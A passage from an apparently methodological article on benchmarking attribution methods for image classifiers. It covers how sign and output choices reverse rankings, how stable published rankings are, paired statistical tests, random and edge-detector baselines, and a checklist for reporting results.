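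*A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) argues that an analysis should include only specifications that rest on assumptions somebody is prepared to defend. When it applied this rule to three well-known multiverses from social science, one finding of fragility survived, another turned out to come from unjustified specifications, and the third was reversed. In an attribution benchmark, the rule would exclude mass accuracy on signed maps, because it can be undefined, and absolute values of a contrastive output, because they count evidence for the other class as support.

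For overlap tests, running the full grid is usually best because most of its settings reuse maps that have already been computed. The evaluator should still name one main setting before scoring, so readers can see that it wasn't picked for its result.

### A worked grid

The scores in this example are invented. An evaluator measures the rank accuracy of three methods under two ways of handling sign and two output values.

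| Setting | A | B | C | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute, logit | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.40 | +0.05 |
| Signed, logit | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.42 | −0.04 |
| Absolute, probability | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.41 | +0.05 |
| Signed, probability | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.43 | −0.06 |
| Mean | 0.535 | 0.535 | 0.415 | 0 |
| Best case | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.43 | +0.05 |
| Worst case | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −0.06 |

If both methods use the same setting, A wins when the evaluator takes absolute values and B wins otherwise. If each method uses its best setting, A wins. The methods tie when averaged across settings, and B wins when each is judged by its worst setting. Three evaluators could therefore publish three different conclusions from this table without making any calculation errors.

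The last column shows that the reversal comes mostly from the choice between absolute and signed values. The gap averages +0.05 with absolute values and −0.05 with signed ones, but only +0.005 with logits and −0.005 with probabilities. Analysis of variance, which divides variation among its sources, attributes 98% of the variation in the gap to sign, 1% to the output value and 1% to their interaction. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) describes a flexible version, functional ANOVA, for large multiverses, but warns that it explains a fitted model of the results, which may miss some of the patterns in them. The four settings here form a complete grid, so analyzing them requires no fitted model.

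The tie on average also depends on which options are in the grid. Squaring a map ranks its pixels in the same order as taking absolute values, so adding squared maps would repeat the two absolute-value rows. A's mean would rise to 0.553 and B's only to 0.537, although the evaluator would have learned nothing new. To avoid this, near-duplicate options should be counted as one.

Knowing which methods are being compared helps more than averaging. If A is the plain gradient and B is occlusion, the evaluator should take the absolute values of A's scores and keep the signs of B's, and A then wins on the logit, 0.60 to 0.54. If A is occlusion and B is the gradient, the treatment is reversed and B wins, 0.55 to 0.50. Like the per-family settings in BackX, this applies different rules to different methods, so the evaluator should justify the rule by what the scores mean, state it in advance and publish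 the full table as well.

A and B both beat C in all four settings, but neither consistently beats the other. The smallest margin over C is 0.03, for A with signed values and probabilities, so a statistical test matters most there.

Spearman's rank correlation summarises how similar two rankings of m methods are:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (m(m² − 1))

Here d is the change in a method's rank. Between the first two settings, A and B each move by one place and C doesn't move, so ρ = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. The two absolute settings give the same ranking, as do the two signed ones, so each of those pairs has a correlation of 1. The average over all six pairs is 0.67.

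Such averages can hide a change in which method ranks first. With eight methods, ρ is still 0.86 if the best method falls to fourth place and the next three each move up one. An evaluator should therefore also report how often each method ranks first and the order of each pair of methods in every setting.

### How stable published rankings are

The largest study of this kind is Meta-Rank, a 2024 benchmark from *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*. It covers eight methods, six network architectures and four datasets, and removes pixels in two orders, most relevant first or least relevant first. Not every network is tested on every dataset, so there are 26 test cases instead of 48.

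The researchers compared rankings across three networks and three datasets, and counted a correlation above 0.8 as strong. Of the pairs of rankings they compared, 2 of 18 were strongly correlated when only the network changed, 5 of 18 when only the dataset changed, and none of 9 when only the order of removal changed. ROAD, a method of filling in removed pixels that others had designed to make rankings more consistent, produced no strong correlation in the four cases the researchers tried. But rankings stayed much the same at different stages of training a single network.

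A method may explain one network better than another, so a ranking that changes between networks doesn't necessarily mean the benchmark is faulty. The disagreement between the two removal orders is more worrying, since the network, dataset and maps are the same. But one order tests how well a method identifies the most important pixels and the other tests how well it identifies the least important ones, and a method can do the first well and the second badly.

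Meta-Rank combines all the cases into one score κ per method. If P is the share of cases in which method p beats method q, the scores should satisfy

κ(p) − κ(q) = log [P / (1 − P)]

Gradient times input came first with 2.32, Integrated Gradients second with 2.07, and Deconvnet last with −3.97. With natural logarithms, the gap of 0.25 between the top two corresponds to winning about 56% of the cases, or roughly 15 of 26, which is weak evidence that one is better. The formula also fails when one method always beats another. In the invented grid, A and B would score equally, but their lead over C would be infinite.

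Rankings can also vary from image to image. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed measures of reliability from psychological testing to study this. They treat each image as a rater that ranks the methods, and measure agreement with Krippendorff's α:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives 1 and random rankings give about 0. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable.

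Tomsett and colleagues tested four attribution methods and an edge detector on the 10,000 test photos of CIFAR-10. The highest α was 0.48, for removing the 100 most relevant pixels first and replacing them with the average colour. Without the edge detector, which consistently did badly on that test, α was 0.37, and it fell to 0.13 when random colours were used instead of the average. Using random colours also changed the top-ranked method from gradient times input to SHAP. Gradient times input ranked last when the least relevant pixels were removed first. The researchers present these results as an illustration from one model and dataset, not a general conclusion about such tests.

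The average ranking can be estimated precisely even when α is low. If A beats B on 55% of 10,000 images, the standard error is only half a percentage point, so A is clearly better on average but has only about a 55% chance of beating B on the next image. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) recommends checking α because a ranking that holds on nearly all test images will probably hold on new ones. An evaluator can also calculate α across settings by treating each setting as a rater.

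*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a more recent review of evaluation measures, includes hyperparameter sensitivity among them. Researchers can measure it by checking how much a method's maps or test scores change across settings. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) recommends using measures that rank methods consistently to choose among them, but leaves a systematic study of the measures' own settings to future work.

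### Paired tests

Some images are hard for every method, so the evaluator should compare methods image by image. Write σ for the standard deviation of each method's scores and r for the correlation between them. The standard deviation of the difference is

√(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2r·σ_A·σ_B)

If both methods have σ = 0.30 and their scores correlate at r = 0.8, the standard deviation of the per-image difference is 0.19, compared with 0.42 if the scores were uncorrelated. On 1,000 images, a mean difference of 0.02 is then 3.3 standard errors from zero instead of 1.5.

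With more than two methods, a common procedure starts with the Friedman test, which ranks the methods within each block of data and checks whether their average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. If they do, pairwise tests show which methods differ. Saifullah and colleagues use Wilcoxon signed-rank tests with Holm's correction for the number of comparisons. Many differences that looked large in their rankings were not significant, and two of their measures separated almost no methods. One of these measures, monotonicity, can only be 0 or 1, and slight noise made it 0 in nearly every case.

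The choice of block determines what the result applies to. If the blocks are images, the result applies to new images for the same network. Nishankar and colleagues use networks as blocks, so their result concerns how methods compare across networks. With 11 methods and eight networks, two methods had to differ by at least 5.34 places in average rank to count as different. Using four times as many networks would halve that threshold.

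Settings should never serve as blocks in such a test, because they are not random samples and the evaluator could reach significance by adding enough near-duplicates. It is better to run the paired test separately in each setting. Claiming that A beats B in every setting requires a significant result for A in each one, but no correction for multiple tests. The correction is essential for claiming that A beats B in at least one setting.

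### Baselines that ignore the model

A random map shows what score chance would produce, and an edge detector shows how well an evaluator can do from the image alone. Both should go through the same post-processing as the real maps in every setting of the grid, as should the random maps used to check smoothing.

In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) compared 16 attribution methods with four such baselines: two edge detectors (the Sobel and Laplace filters), random numbers, and the image itself. They took absolute values of every map. The task was to recognise shapes made of four blocks on various backgrounds. When the background was smooth and the shapes' positions varied, the Laplace filter beat nearly all the attribution methods, probably because the shapes had the only sharp edges in the image. If the filter scores 0.7 on such images, a score of 0.6 is a poor result for an attribution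 method, because the filter doesn't use the model at all.

Tomsett and colleagues found a similar problem in a deletion test, where their edge detector was among the best methods when they removed the least relevant pixels first. They explain that the detector gives low scores to large areas of even colour, which lose little information when the average colour replaces them. Researchers should not use a test to choose between real attribution methods if an edge detector can do this well on it.

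### What to report

IPMAN, a 2026 project on charts for multiverse analyses, starts from the complaint that current charts make it hard to see which specifications produce which results. *IPMAN* (2026) blames much of this on how researchers draw them. For a benchmark of attribution methods, a plain table of scores by method and setting avoids the problem. A complete report should contain:

- the question, and the class and output value that follow from it
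- how the evaluator selected the images, with separate scores for correct and wrong predictions
- for each method, the formula, layer, baseline, number of samples, library and version, including any defaults
- the post-processing steps in order, with the treatment of sign and the pooling rule
- the settings of the test, such as the replacement for deleted pixels, the number removed at each step, and any threshold
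- which choices the evaluator fixed, tuned or varied, on which data, and how many options each method had
- the score of every method in every setting, not only the mean or the best
- random and edge-detector baselines with the same post-processing
- paired tests, with the blocks named, and the rank correlations between settings
- which pairs of methods keep their order in all settings, and which choice explains each reversal
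- the unprocessed maps or the code, so that others can try different settings

A reader can often spot an uncontrolled comparison without rerunning anything. The warning signs are:

- The text names a method but not its output value or its treatment of sign.
- Some scores come from earlier papers that used other settings.
- The researchers tuned their own method and ran the others on defaults.
- One method uses the last layer while another uses the input.
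- The settings differ between methods, and the only reason given is that they worked best.
- The researchers chose a threshold or blur on the same images that they used for the ranking.
- The lead is smaller than the change that another reasonable setting has caused in similar studies.
- There is no random baseline, or it skips the blur and resizing that the other maps went through.
- The table gives one average per method, with no sign of how it varies across images or settings.
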